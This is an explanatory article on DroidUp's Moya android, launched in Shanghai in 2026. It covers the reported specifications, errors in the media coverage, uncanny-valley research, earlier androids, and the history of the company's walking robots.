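# Moya, DroidUp's human-looking robot with warm skin and facial expressions

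## What DroidUp unveiled in Shanghai

Moya is a walking robot with a human face, heated silicone skin and a camera behind its eyes. It comes from DroidUp, a Shanghai robotics startup also known by its Chinese name, Zhuoyide. DroidUp's founder, Li Qingdu, and his staff showed Moya to the public in late January 2026. They want it to deal with people face to face in hospitals, schools, banks and museums, and have not pitched it for factory work.

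Robot makers call any machine with a roughly human body plan (a head, a trunk, two arms and usually two legs) a humanoid, whatever its surface looks like. An android is a humanoid with skin, hair and a face added to imitate a real person. Moya is an android in this sense, although DroidUp calls it "bionic". Many androids stay in one place, but Moya can walk, and Tangermann, in *This Robot With a Working Human Face Is Incredibly Unsettling*, singled this out as what separates it from most robots of its kind.

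### The event and its date

DroidUp unveiled Moya at Zhangjiang Robotics Valley, a Shanghai industrial park that houses more than 150 companies, according to SlashGear's *'Biomimetic AI Robot' Debuts In China*. The company had held its Global Partner Conference there on 13 December 2025, alongside the park's own forum. A photograph in International Services Shanghai's *Robot valley forges alliances to fuel robotics innovation* (2025) shows officials and company representatives launching a "DroidUp Ecosystem Accelerator", a joint scheme with partners such as Choho and Jingwen Culture and Creative.

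Some weeks later the company opened a new headquarters and showroom in the valley, with Moya as the attraction. Tangermann describes a ribbon-cutting. tech360.tv's *Biomimetic AI Robot Moya Debuts, Boasts 92% Human-Like Walk* includes a picture from DroidUp's account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform, of a pink-haired robot in a white suit next to a woman, with a crowd looking on. At this company event, visitors and camera crews watched the robot smile, nod, hold eye contact and cross a floor under conditions that DroidUp had set.

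DroidUp unveiled Moya in late January 2026, but the exact day is uncertain. eWeek's *China Unveils World’s First ‘Biomimetic AI Robot’ Capable of Human-Like Walking* (2026) and Thu Thao's *China debuts world’s first biomimetic AI robot with humanlike gait* (2026) both give late January. Only Asia Business Daily's *165 cm, 32 kg... "Moya, It's Unsettling Because It Looks Too Human"* gives a precise date, 30 January, which its writer took from Interesting Engineering, a technology news site. That date may well be right, but RoboHorizon's *DroidUp Unveils Moya* (2026), published in January, confirms only the month.

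After RoboHorizon's early report, international coverage picked up on 4 February with New Atlas' *She walks, shows emotion, holds eye contact and is warm*. (The original page has no visible date; the date and the author's name, Bronwyn Thompson (2026), come from a reprint by ISPR Presence News, an academic newsletter.) eWeek and tech360.tv followed on 5 February, and over the next week or so the story spread to Vietnam, South Korea and the New York tabloids. Most of these writers had not been in the showroom and worked from videos and a press release.

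### The reported specification

Moya is 1.65 m tall and weighs about 32 kg, according to eWeek. An adult of that height usually weighs roughly twice as much. DroidUp says Moya's skin temperature is 32 to 36 °C. New Atlas reports that the robot has a rib cage and soft layers that imitate fat and muscle under the silicone.

Moya has one or perhaps two cameras behind its eyes. TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* (2026) has "cameras" in its subheading but "a camera" in its text. The robot's software uses the image to turn its gaze towards whoever is standing in front of it and to make small facial movements in response.

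Moya's body is modular. A DroidUp spokesperson said it can have "different gender characteristics and appearances", according to New Atlas's translation, and SlashGear adds that the underlying hardware stays the same when the exterior changes. According to Tom's Guide's *Meet Moya, the AI that winks, smiles and walks*, DroidUp's press release included pictures of a female version, which the company described with the phrase "elegant friendliness". The company also hinted at a male version with "composed strength".

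Moya has a skeleton that DroidUp calls Walker 3, the successor to a robot that came third in a 2025 half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing. DroidUp's product director, Tang Jun, discussed it on camera with Shanghai Media Group, the city's state-run broadcaster. That is a stronger source than the one eWeek used, a RoboHorizon report cited by Interesting Engineering. Tang said Walker 3 fits inside a realistic torso because it is smaller and lighter than Walker 2. Tangermann, who quotes him, adds, citing the press release, that the Walker 3 platform has several cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) for planning a path and avoiding obstacles.

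A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a part can move, so an elbow that only bends has one, while a shoulder has three. According to da Costa's *Moya Biometric Robot Has 92% Human Walking Accuracy & Body Heat*, Moya's head has 25 degrees of freedom. In June 2026, when DroidUp exhibited Moya at an industry conference in Zhangjiang, ITBear's *全球首款完全仿生机器人Moya进化登场* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese technology site, put the total for the whole body higher than before, at more than 100, and the weight lower, at 30 kg.

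The larger figure is hard to interpret because ITBear does not break it down by body part, and degrees of freedom are not the same as motors. Designers often link joints so that one motor moves several, and the same article describes a similar arrangement at DroidUp, with motors at the hips and cords running to the limbs. The new weight may differ because the robot is lighter, the number was rounded, or only one of the figures includes the battery. It could also be carried over from the old machine, since RoboHorizon had earlier given 30 kg as the weight of the bare Walker 2.

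### Where the claims come from

Almost all published coverage of Moya's launch goes back to DroidUp's WeChat release, a video of about a minute and a half by Shanghai Eye (an English-language channel of Shanghai Media Group), and a slightly shorter video by the South China Morning Post, the Hong Kong newspaper. New Atlas and Tangermann drew on the release and the Shanghai Eye video. Interesting Engineering based its report on the newspaper's video, and much of the later coverage relies on that report. For example, OODA Loop's *World’s first ‘biomimetic AI robot’ Moya debuts with 92% human-like walking accuracy* openly summarizes it, and Thu Thao and Asia Business Daily both cite it. In South Korea, Financial News' *254 Million Won... Skin as Warm as a Human* (2026) relied on the New York Post.

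Li Qingdu told Shanghai Eye that a robot meant to serve people should be warm, almost like a living being. New Atlas and TechRadar both garble the end of his sentence as "people can people can connect with". The shared error is hard to explain unless one copied the other or both used the same faulty transcript. Tangermann's version doesn't have the error and includes a few words that the other two left out.

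Twenty articles that give Moya's weight as 32 kg are repeating one statement, not independently confirming it. That statement is also hard to trace to DroidUp, because articles usually give the height and weight without attribution but introduce the temperature range and gait figure with "DroidUp claims". A marketplace listing, mvshop's *DroidUp · MOYA*, still had "not disclosed" under both height and weight in August 2026.

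### Two versions of "the world's first"

DroidUp claims a world first with Moya, but English-language outlets report the claim in different words. eWeek, TechRadar and Tom's Guide give it as "the world's first fully biomimetic embodied intelligent robot". New Atlas quotes the company's launch material, in which Moya is the first "highly bionic" robot to combine human aesthetics with "advanced humanoid movement".

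Part of the difference comes from translation. The Chinese word *fangsheng* literally means "imitating life", and translators render it as either "biomimetic" or "bionic". SlashGear uses a hybrid, "fully bionic". In English, "biomimetic" describes anything that copies the form or function of a living body, while "bionic" tends to suggest an artificial limb. Chinese robot makers mostly use *fangsheng* for a human-like appearance. Tangermann's translation of the release ends with "advanced humanoid sports" where New Atlas has "movement", almost certainly because the Chinese *yundong* can mean either.

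But "fully" and "highly" are different claims in any language. The "highly bionic" version is the modest claim that Moya is the first robot to combine a very human appearance with good walking, which anyone can check against earlier androids. "Fully biomimetic" is much bolder and, taken literally, false, since Moya runs on electric motors and sees through cameras. "Embodied intelligent" adds less than it seems to, because embodied AI is any AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a living room arguably qualifies.

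The bolder version stuck, and by June ITBear was using the phrase "fully biomimetic robot" in a headline. DroidUp had by then supplied a definition with three layers. First, the body must be light and safe. Second, the robot must express emotion naturally, and detect and respond to it in others. Third, it must be able to start an interaction itself and follow the context. These are reasonable goals for a companion robot, but DroidUp set no thresholds for them, such as a maximum weight or a minimum accuracy in reading emotions, so nobody can say whether Moya meets the definition or whether an earlier robot met it first.

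### Errors in the retelling

Some of the mistakes are harmless. TechRadar twice calls the robot "Mora", and ISPR's excerpts from TechRadar repeat the error. Tom's Guide calls it "Maya" in its opening sentence. Asia Business Daily names the manufacturer as "Deuroideueop", a romanization of the Korean spelling of DroidUp.

"Biometric" is a worse error because it is a real word for something else, technology that measures bodies, usually to identify people by their fingerprints, faces or irises. Glaze (2026) was using it for Moya by 9 February in *Chinese AI company unveils $173K ‘biometric’ robot built for human companionship*. Goel put "fully biometric" inside quotation marks in *China’s $173K Humanoid Robot Is More Human Than Ever*, as if it were DroidUp's own term, and da Costa uses "biometric" in the headline but "biomimetic" in the text. A reader could easily conclude that the cameras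 behind Moya's eyes are there to identify people, although DroidUp's launch claims concern eye contact and expression.

The price was misreported too. The reported starting price is 1.2 million yuan, or about $173,000, but da Costa gives a figure approaching $9,000, about a twentieth of that. The error probably comes from confusing yuan with yen, which share the symbol ¥. TechRadar printed the price as "¥1.2 million", and both tech360.tv and Stuff's *Meet Moya, the warm-skinned AI robot* took the currency to be yen. A yen is worth roughly two thirds of a US cent, so 1.2 million yen would be nearly $8,000. This is close to da Costa's figure, but da Costa doesn't show the calculation, so the explanation is a guess.

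Dates became less reliable in later coverage. eWeek's *China's $170K 'Social Companion' Robot Draws Awe, Unease Worldwide* (2026), published on 13 April, dates Moya's debut to "this month", although eWeek had covered the January event in February. Olivier's *Moya* (2026), published in October by the French site Journal du Geek, opens with the same two jokes New Atlas had opened with eight months earlier, about robots that drop plates and androids that need ten minutes to deal with a fridge.

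Some coverage exaggerated how naturally Moya moves. Daily Galaxy's *Meet Moya* (May 2026) says the robot has neither the mechanical whir nor the jerky pivot that give most robots away. But in the launch footage, Tangermann heard the actuators clicking as Moya moved stiffly past the camera, and SlashGear also noticed the stiffness. DroidUp claims that Moya's walk is 92% similar to a human's. Da Costa described this figure as "not marketing fluff" but something measurable, while TechRadar's writer was more careful and pointed out that nobody had explained how DroidUp measured it.

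### What DroidUp has not published

Werner's *DroidUp Shows ‘Biomimetic’ Humanoid Robot* found no detailed technical documentation and no independent evaluation of Moya's performance. DroidUp had shown the robot mainly at exhibitions and in demonstration areas, and had announced no field trials. RoboHorizon also noted that the company said little about Walker 3 around the launch, and Asia Business Daily noted the same about the core technology in general.

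ITBear's later article, published in June, added new figures and a description of the drive system, but no test results. mvshop's listing describes the skin temperature and the gait figure as "reported values, not independently measured". No technical paper on Moya has come to light, nor has a data sheet explaining how DroidUp obtained its numbers or a hands-on test by anyone outside the company. Reporters have seen the robot in person, and the Shanghai Eye video shows it shifting its pupils to meet one reporter's eyes. The video provides some outside evidence, but only of a single encounter at DroidUp's own event.

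DroidUp could publish a proper data sheet without giving away trade secrets. It would list where on the body the skin reaches 32 to 36 °C, at what room temperature, and for how long on one battery charge. It would also specify whether the 32 kg weight includes the battery.

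## Human-looking robots and the uncanny valley before 2026

Roboticists have disagreed for more than half a century about whether anyone should build a robot that looks like Moya. The argument goes back to a short essay that Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published in 1970 in *Energy*, an obscure Japanese journal. Mori thought that people like robots more as the robots look more human, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human, and then turns out not to be, unsettles them. He called this dip *bukimi no tani*. The English name, "uncanny valley", first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012).

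### Mori's curve

Mori's *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), the authorised English translation of the essay, presents the idea as a graph. The horizontal axis is human likeness, and the vertical axis is *shinwakan*, a word Mori coined, translated as "affinity". An industrial robot arm sits near the origin because hardly anyone feels anything for it, and a toy robot with a face and limbs sits halfway up the first hill. The curve then falls below zero before rising to its highest point, a healthy human being. Mori based the graph on his own experience and some well-chosen examples, without measurements.

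The best of these is an artificial hand. Prosthetic makers had begun to copy wrinkles, veins, fingernails and even fingerprints, so that at a glance the hand passed for real. Then somebody shakes it. The grip is limp and boneless, the texture is wrong and the hand is cold, and whatever warmth the person felt towards it turns into unease. (DroidUp heats Moya's skin, which would remove one of these cues.)

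Movement makes the hills in Mori's graph higher and the valley deeper. Mori observed that a factory robot becomes more likeable when its gripper moves like a hand, with human-like acceleration and braking, while a lifelike prosthetic hand becomes more disturbing when its fingers start to close. He also described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its designer found that the speed of the smile was crucial, because the same sequence of movements looked creepy instead of happy at half speed.

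Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, with moderate human likeness and considerable affinity, because aiming for the second risks a fall into the valley. His examples were eyeglasses, which look nothing like eyes but can still suit a face, and a carved wooden hand with jointed fingers and no fingerprints. He still held this view in 2012, when he said he had no wish to build a robot for the far side of the valley and spoke warmly of Asimo, Honda's walking robot, which is clearly a machine. DroidUp disregarded this advice with Moya, giving it a human appearance, warm skin and facial expressions.

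### Photographs of faces and a game of trust

For decades hardly anyone tested the uncanny valley, and early tests often used a handful of robots or computer blends of a robot's face with a human one. In *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (2016), Maya Mathur, a biostatistician, and David Reichling, a physiologist, tried to improve on this by using 80 pictures of real robots. According to Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?*, they searched Google Images and took the first 80 that met their criteria, leaving out toys and copies of famous people. One group of online participants rated how mechanical or human each face looked. A separate group of 342 people rated how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with each robot. As the faces looked more human, liking rose at first, then dropped well below neutral, and recovered for the most human ones.

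Mathur and Reichling also tested whether people act on such feelings, using a game from economics. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* describes how it worked. The player had a sum of imaginary money and decided how much to send to the robot in the picture. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the robot supposedly chose how much to give back. Playing well earned a real bonus, so sending a lot was a sign of trust. The amounts sent also showed a valley, but Discover reports that it disappeared when the researchers kept only the faces without much emotion, while the valley in liking remained. The trust result is therefore less robust, though it is more relevant to a company that wants its robot to work in a hospital or a bank.

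In 2020 Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, in *Uncanny but not confusing*, repeated the exercise with tighter controls. They used 182 frontal photographs with neutral expressions, 122 of robots and 60 of people, and 358 participants at six universities in four countries. The question about liking asked participants to imagine consulting the robot at a museum's information booth, which resembles one of DroidUp's sales pitches. Both scales ran from −100 to +100, and the human-likeness scale went from extremely mechanical to extremely human.

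The curve had the shape Mori drew, but in a different position. Liking reached a first peak of −18 for faces at −81 on the scale, fell to −67 for faces at −24, and climbed to +60 for faces at +93. The creepiest robots looked somewhat more mechanical than human, whereas Mori had put the bottom of the valley close to full likeness. The first peak, which Mori had considered safe, was below zero, so participants mildly disliked even the plainly mechanical faces. Mathur and colleagues concluded that a deliberately mechanical design could severely limit a robot's social success, which is an argument for DroidUp's approach.

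This argument is weaker than it looks because much of the curve's rise out of the valley probably comes from photographs of actual people, which averaged 71.5 on the scale of likeness, while the robots averaged −53.5. If raters placed Moya's silicone face past the middle of the scale, the curve would put it on the rising side, but a still photograph leaves out the voice, the motors and the walk.

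### An android in a brain scanner

Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues, in *The thing that should not be* (2012), studied movement using Repliee Q2, a Japanese android with silicone skin and a face moulded from a living woman's. It has 42 degrees of freedom, all in the head and upper body. The researchers filmed it performing actions such as waving, drinking from a cup and wiping a table. They then removed its clothes and as much of its covering as they could, hid the remaining silicone, and filmed the same programmed movements again. They also filmed the woman herself performing the actions. Viewers therefore saw a human moving naturally, an android that looked human but moved mechanically, and the same android with its machinery exposed.

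Twenty adults watched the two-second clips in a brain scanner, and the team could use data from 19 of them. A brain area that processes some feature of a clip usually responds less when the clip is repeated, and the size of the drop indicates how involved the area is in processing that feature. The team measured this drop in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, a region on each side of the brain that helps link seen actions to one's own. On the left side, the drop was 0.81% of the signal for the android, 0.42% for the woman and 0.30% for the bare machine. The results on the right side were similar.

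Since the bare machine and the android made identical movements, stiffness alone can't explain the difference. Saygin and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts human motion when it sees a human body, and has to process an error when the motion turns out to be mechanical. This explanation fits Moya well, since it has a realistic face and a stiff walk. But participants did not rate the android's eeriness in the scanner, and Saygin and colleagues say they cannot establish a causal link to the uncanny valley. A later imaging paper, *Subthalamic nucleus detects unnatural android movement*, locates a response to an android's odd motion in a different place, a small nucleus deep in the brain.

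Evidence on walking is thin. Destephe, Brandao and colleagues wrote in *Walking in the uncanny valley* (2015) that many researchers had studied the design of robots' faces and bodies, but only a few had studied how robots' movements affect people. Some of the existing evidence contradicts Mori. Piwek and colleagues found that realistic motion made animated characters more acceptable, especially those in the deepest part of the valley. If that holds for physical robots, a better gait would help Moya more than it would help a robot with a metal face.

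### Meeting an android three times

Pictures and clips can't show whether people get used to an android. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) had 60 Japanese students each meet a robot in person, and analysed data from 58 of them. Some met Geminoid HI-2, a seated android built as a copy of a real man. The others met Robovie R2, which has a head and arms but no human face. Each student watched a short video of the robot, chatted briefly with it, and then did two mock job interviews in which the robot was either encouraging or rude. After each stage, the student filled in questionnaires behind a screen.

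Students rated the android eerier than the machine-like robot, 3.31 against 3.01 on a five-point scale. Eeriness ratings for both robots fell slightly, from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A reaction-time test of unconscious associations detected no change.

The results for liking were different. Students liked a friendly Robovie (4.15) more than a rude one (3.26), but the android's manner made no significant difference to how much they liked it. Złotowski and colleagues take this to mean that an uncanny robot cannot overcome a bad first impression by being friendly. If they are right, that is bad news for a companion robot. But the researchers deliberately made the android uncanny by giving the copy of a grown man a synthetic, childlike voice and jerky movements. The whole procedure also took only about an hour,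 so it is little guide to how a nurse or a teacher would feel about a robot they saw every day for a year.

### Slopes, cliffs and missing robots

Two large reviews from 2022 appear to disagree. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) screened 468 studies and kept 72, with 247 effect sizes. They found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, which counts as large in psychology. The effect was largest when experimenters distorted faces (1.46), and still 1.20 when they compared distinct existing figures such as robots, animated characters and people.

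In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs reviewed 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 robot ratings. They included only experiments that used real robots, or photographs or videos of them, and the same standard questionnaire. People liked robots better as human likeness rose from low to medium. There was too little data to show what happened beyond that, because the median robot scored 2.61 out of 5 for human likeness and very few scored high. A third of the ratings were of NAO, a small robot that looks like a toy. Moving robots seemed more human to people, but not necessarily more likeable.

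The two results are compatible. Diel and colleagues show that experimenters can reliably produce the uncanny feeling, often with doctored or animated faces. Mara and her co-authors show that researchers have rarely measured it with physical androids, the class of robot Moya belongs to.

Diel and colleagues list several critics who doubt the shape of the curve. Kätsyri and colleagues found that affinity rises with human likeness, an "uncanny slope", while Cheetham and colleagues found that familiarity grew from avatar to human and called this a "happy valley". Christoph Bartneck's group has reported conflicting results. In one experiment, people preferred toy robots and humanoids to real humans, which led the group to describe the curve as a cliff, where liking falls and does not recover as human likeness increases. In another, people liked a highly realistic android as much as a human, and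 its movement did not make them like it less.

Defenders of the valley have decent replies. Mathur and colleagues point out that many experiments used as few as three images, all from the very human end of the range. If the valley's lowest point falls among less human-looking images, such experiments would measure only the rise after it and miss the dip. In blended images, half-transparent features may look creepy for reasons unrelated to human likeness. Ho and MacDorman objected to Bartneck's result with the android because the questionnaire scales overlapped with each other and with a general impression of warmth. More recent experiments have also found a valley by timing how quickly people link pictures of robot faces with positive or negative words, rather than asking for opinions.

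In *No Place for Robots*, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson objects that people treat Mori's guess almost as a law of nature, after more than ten thousand English-language articles and chapters in about a decade. Her objection is a good one when reporters use "uncanny valley" as an explanation, because the term only describes a reaction, and a robot's maker needs to know the cause.

### What might cause the unease

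The explanation with the most support is mismatch, the idea that a face or body disturbs people when some of its features look human and others do not. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay tested it with 548 participants in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, using humans, animals and objects that ranged from computer-animated to real. Inconsistent realism made the figures eerier, but uncertainty about their category did not. If mismatch is the cause, each improvement to Moya's skin or face would make a stiff walk and clicking motors stand out more, so DroidUp would need to improve everything together or make the face plainer.

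In the older rival explanation, which goes back to the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch in 1906, the unease comes from the difficulty of deciding whether the thing is human. This leads to nearly the opposite prediction about Moya's walk. A stiff step should relieve the unease because it immediately shows that Moya is a robot. The unease should be strongest when someone briefly glimpses Moya standing still in a crowd. In a showroom, where visitors have come to see a robot, hardly anyone would feel it.

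Mathur and colleagues tested whether confusion about a face's category explains why people dislike it. They tracked the computer mouse while participants sorted faces into "robot" and "human", since a hesitant person's cursor wavers between the two buttons. The boundary between the two categories fell at 42.5 on their scale of human likeness, far from the creepiest faces at −24, which nearly everyone easily identified as robots. Confusion accounted for between −2% and 8% of the effect of human likeness on liking, which is practically none. But Strait and colleagues, who showed 72 people pictures of 60 robots and humans, concluded in *Understanding the Uncanny* that atypical features and ambiguous category both put people off. The results may conflict because ambiguous figures often have mismatched features as well, and it takes careful design to separate the two effects.

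Gray and Wegner proposed that a robot becomes unsettling when it seems able to feel, because people expect machines to lack feelings. A human who seems to lack feelings is unsettling for the same reason, since people expect humans to have them. If they are right, people's reaction to Moya depends heavily on its eyes and small expressions and hardly at all on its gait, and a more convincing face could make the reaction worse. The theory does not easily explain why people attribute feelings to pets and cartoon characters without finding them unsettling.

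Mori suspected that the uncanny valley came from an instinct for self-preservation that keeps people away from corpses and other nearby dangers. Later writers narrowed this to disease, arguing that an almost-human figure with odd skin or movements resembles someone who is ill, and that disgust keeps the observer at a distance. If so, a limp or lopsided step should put people off more than a slow one, sallow or blotchy skin should put them off strongly, and warm skin should help a little because a corpse is cold.

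An experiment could distinguish some of these accounts. Researchers could film Moya walking and standing, with its face visible and with its face covered, and ask viewers to rate each clip. The mismatch account predicts that the walk worsens ratings most when the face is visible. Gray and Wegner's theory predicts that the face has a large effect and the walk a small one. Saygin's team did a similar experiment with Repliee Q2 more than a decade before Moya.

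### Androids before Moya

DroidUp's more modest claim is that Moya is the world's first robot to combine a very human appearance with advanced humanoid movement. Several teams had worked on that combination since 2005.

| Robot | Walking | Face and skin | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert HUBO, South Korea, 2005 | Yes | Moving rubber face of Albert Einstein on a hard white body | Mostly programmed |
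| Repliee Q2, Japan, mid-2000s | No, upper body only | Silicone, modelled on a living woman | Mostly programmed |
| "Beauty robot", China, 2006 | No sign of a walk on two legs | Human-looking female figure | Recognised speech, set replies |
| Geminoid series, Japan, from 2006 | No, seated | Silicone copy of a living person | Remote operator |
| HRP-4C, Japan, 2009 | Yes | Realistic face and hands, hard body shell | Mostly programmed |
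| Sophia, Hong Kong, 2016 | Only with added legs, in 2018 | Soft rubber face, transparent back of the skull | Scripts and chat software |
| Ameca, Britain, 2021 | No | Expressive grey face, visible machinery | Chat software or an operator |
| Moya, China, 2026 | Yes, in demonstrations | Heated silicone over soft padding | Not independently tested |

HRP-4C is the hardest case for DroidUp. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology built it to look like a young woman, 1.58 m tall and weighing 43 kg, and in 2009 it walked for the press with a moving, lifelike face. Its engineers later gave it a more natural step, with straighter knees and a push from the toes. They had also read Mori's work on the uncanny valley, and said they had made the face look more like Japanese animation so that it would not be too realistic. Below the neck it had a hard silver and black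 shell, so nobody would have mistaken it for a person from a distance.

Albert HUBO came even earlier. Engineers at KAIST, a South Korean research university, worked with the American roboticist David Hanson to give their walking robot a head modeled on Einstein's. The face was made of Hanson's rubbery material, which wrinkled like skin. The result looked absurd, with a famous old face on a body like a small spacesuit, but it could walk and make facial expressions. Sophia, from Hanson's later company, took a few steps in January 2018 on legs from the same Hubo family. The company had to borrow the legs, which suggests how separate work on faces and work on walking had remained. Face specialists mostly built seated or standing figures, while walking specialists mostly left the face off.

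China had a tradition of human-looking robot receptionists well before DroidUp. In 2006, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a "beauty robot" meant to welcome visitors to a science museum, one of the jobs DroidUp now intends for Moya. Ameca's makers, by contrast, gave their very expressive robot a grey face and left its machinery visible so that it would still look like a robot, which is fairly close to what Mori recommended.

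The first walking robot with a realistic face appeared about twenty years before Moya, and sex doll manufacturers had already sold heated silicone for years. In November 2025, a couple of months before Moya, the Chinese carmaker Xpeng showed IRON, a walking humanoid with soft skin, a padded body and a curved screen in place of a face. IRON walked so smoothly that staff cut open its leg covering on stage to prove there was no person inside.

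Moya's combination of two-legged walking, an expressive human face, and heated skin over soft padding does seem to be new. None of the earlier androids in the table had all of these features. This claim is narrower than DroidUp's "fully biomimetic" slogan, but it is defensible. Moya's low weight is also an achievement if DroidUp's figure is right, since the robot would be 11 kg lighter than HRP-4C despite being 7 cm taller.

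A real first in autonomy would matter most, but autonomy is also the hardest thing to prove with a demonstration. When students described their strengths and weaknesses to Geminoid HI-2, it nodded and murmured at suitable moments, but a person in another room chose when it did so. A visitor who sees Moya smile back cannot tell from the smile alone whether software or an operator produced it. To settle the question, DroidUp would have to let outsiders test the robot with no staff at the controls.

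## How DroidUp's robots walk, from 2015 to Moya

Li Qingdu had worked on walking machines for about eleven years before DroidUp gave one a human face. He began in November 2014 at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications in south-western China and is now a professor at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology. He founded DroidUp in 2021 as Shenzhen Xingzhe Robotics. *Xingzhe* means "walker", and Moya's skeleton, Walker 3, is the third machine with that name.

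### Walker 1 and its 134 kilometres

In October 2015 Walker 1 walked 134.03 km around an indoor track on one battery charge. It completed 1,405 laps in 54 hours and 34 minutes, according to Swatman's (2015) report for Guinness World Records, *Quadruped robot made in China walks over 134 km*. Its average speed was about 2.5 km/h, a slow walking pace. The previous record was 65.2 km, set by Cornell University's Ranger in 2011. Li's team had little money. The Chinese reporters Li and Huang (2015), in *重庆高校研发大长腿机器人创吉尼斯世界纪录 超美国顶尖大学*, write that the team bought the main motors second-hand online and printed or filed many of the other parts itself.

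The record is for a quadruped, a robot with four legs, which seems odd for the ancestor of a humanoid. Ranger's design explains it. Ranger's two outer legs move together as one leg and its two inner legs move together as the other, so from the side it walks like a person, but it cannot topple sideways. Bhounsule, Cortell and colleagues (2013), in *Low-bandwidth reflex-based control for lower power walking*, call it a four-legged "biped". Popular Science's *Chinese Walking Robot Sets Distance Record* describes Walker 1's design as similar. Li and Huang mention a head, two ears and four long legs on a robot a little over a metre tall. (Ranger also had ears, made of foam, to cushion its falls.)

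Walker 1 therefore avoided half of the balance problem that Moya has to solve. Guinness World Records keeps a separate record for humanoids, which *Longest journey walked by a humanoid robot* credits to the A2, a robot from the Shanghai company AgiBot that walked 106.286 km in November 2025. Walker 1 went further on one charge, while AgiBot's staff swapped the A2's batteries along the way, according to China Daily (2025). But the A2 had only two legs, and it walked from Suzhou to Shanghai, while Walker 1 walked around a gymnasium.

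### How efficient was it?

Engineers compare walking machines by their cost of transport, which is the energy a machine uses divided by its weight and the distance it covers:

COT = E / (m·g·d)

Here E is the energy in joules, m the mass in kilograms, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and d the distance in metres. The units cancel, and a lower number means a more efficient walker.

Li and Huang report that Walker 1 had three batteries with a combined rating of 0.7992 kWh. That is 2.88 million joules, or about 21.5 joules per metre of its walk. Ranger's batteries held 0.493 kWh, or 27.2 joules per metre, so Walker 1 used about a fifth less energy per metre.

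The last step in calculating cost of transport is to divide by weight, but neither Swatman nor Li and Huang give Walker 1's mass. Ranger weighed 9.9 kg and had a cost of transport of 0.28. If Walker 1 weighed the same, its cost of transport would be 0.22. At 7.8 kg it would match Ranger, and if it was any lighter, it would be less efficient than Ranger despite going twice as far. The record shows excellent endurance, but not that Li's team beat Cornell on efficiency.

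All the figures in this table except Walker 1's come from Bhounsule and colleagues, who estimated some of them from battery capacity or pump power.

| Walker | Cost of transport |
|---|---|
| Unpowered machine on a 3° slope | 0.05 |
| Ranger, with a computer-optimised gait | 0.19 |
| Cornell's earlier powered biped | 0.2 |
| Walker 1, if it weighed as much as Ranger | 0.22 |
| Ranger, on its record walk | 0.28 |
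| A person | about 0.3 |
| Honda's ASIMO, 2005 | about 3.2 |
| Boston Dynamics' PETMAN and Atlas | about 5 |

When Ranger walked with its most efficient gait, its sensors, processors and communications used 45% of the power, and only about 21% went into moving the robot. Moya also has to power cameras, a moving face and heated skin, so efficient legs would not guarantee long battery life.

### Walking without motors

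Ranger's low energy use goes back to an idea that the engineer Tad McGeer set out in his 1990 paper *Passive Dynamic Walking*. McGeer built a machine with legs and knees but no motors, and found that it would walk steadily down a shallow slope after a push. The body tips forward over the standing leg like an upside-down pendulum while the other leg swings like an ordinary one. Each footfall loses some energy, which the machine regains by moving downhill. Over a distance d on a slope of angle γ, a machine of mass m drops by d·sin γ and so uses m·g·d·sin γ of energy. Dividing by its weight times the distance, m·g·d, gives sin γ, which is 0.05 at about three degrees. Human muscles do roughly as much mechanical work per unit of weight and distance on level ground, although people burn several times as much energy in food.

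Collins, Ruina and colleagues then built three robots that walked on level ground, powered by small motors instead of a slope. In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005), they reported that these robots needed less energy and less control than other powered robots, and walked more naturally. The more natural gait makes the approach attractive to a company that wants its robot to walk like a person.

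The drawback is poor stability. Bhounsule and colleagues report that if something nudges a typical passive walker, at least 60% of the disturbance usually remains after the next step. If exactly 60% remains after each step, about 8% is left after five. That recovery is fast enough in a quiet laboratory, but in a hospital corridor a second bump may come before the robot has recovered from the first. The researchers call even the best passive walkers "fussy". For Ranger, they kept the light legs and the springs but added a simple controller that adjusted the gait at particular moments in each step.

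ASIMO's engineers had put control first, keeping its feet flat on the ground and its knees bent so that the motors could always correct its posture. Walking this way is tiring for a person, and it makes a robot's knee motors work hard too. *Human-Like Hip Motion Cuts Modeled Biped Robot Walking Energy by 14%* (Nandi, 2026) describes a simulation that measures part of this extra effort. A simple two-legged robot used about 14% less energy over the same distance when its hips rose and fell as human hips do than when they stayed at a constant height, which forces the knees to bend. The difference arose mostly because the standing knee did less work. Because this was a two-dimensional simulation, the exact percentage may not hold for a real robot.

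Bent knees are also the reason most humanoids don't walk in a very human way, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Firm unveils straight-knee walking robot* (2025).

### Walker 2 and the half-marathon

DroidUp released Walker 2, a two-legged humanoid, in 2024. According to RoboHorizon, it was 1.7 m tall and could move at up to 3 m/s. On 19 April 2025 it came third in Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots.

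Only six of the 21 robots completed the course, according to ASME's *Walking Before They Run*, and the winner, Tiangong Ultra, fell once and needed three battery changes. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) gives the winning time as 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. That is an average of about 2.2 m/s, so Walker 2 presumably averaged well below its top speed.

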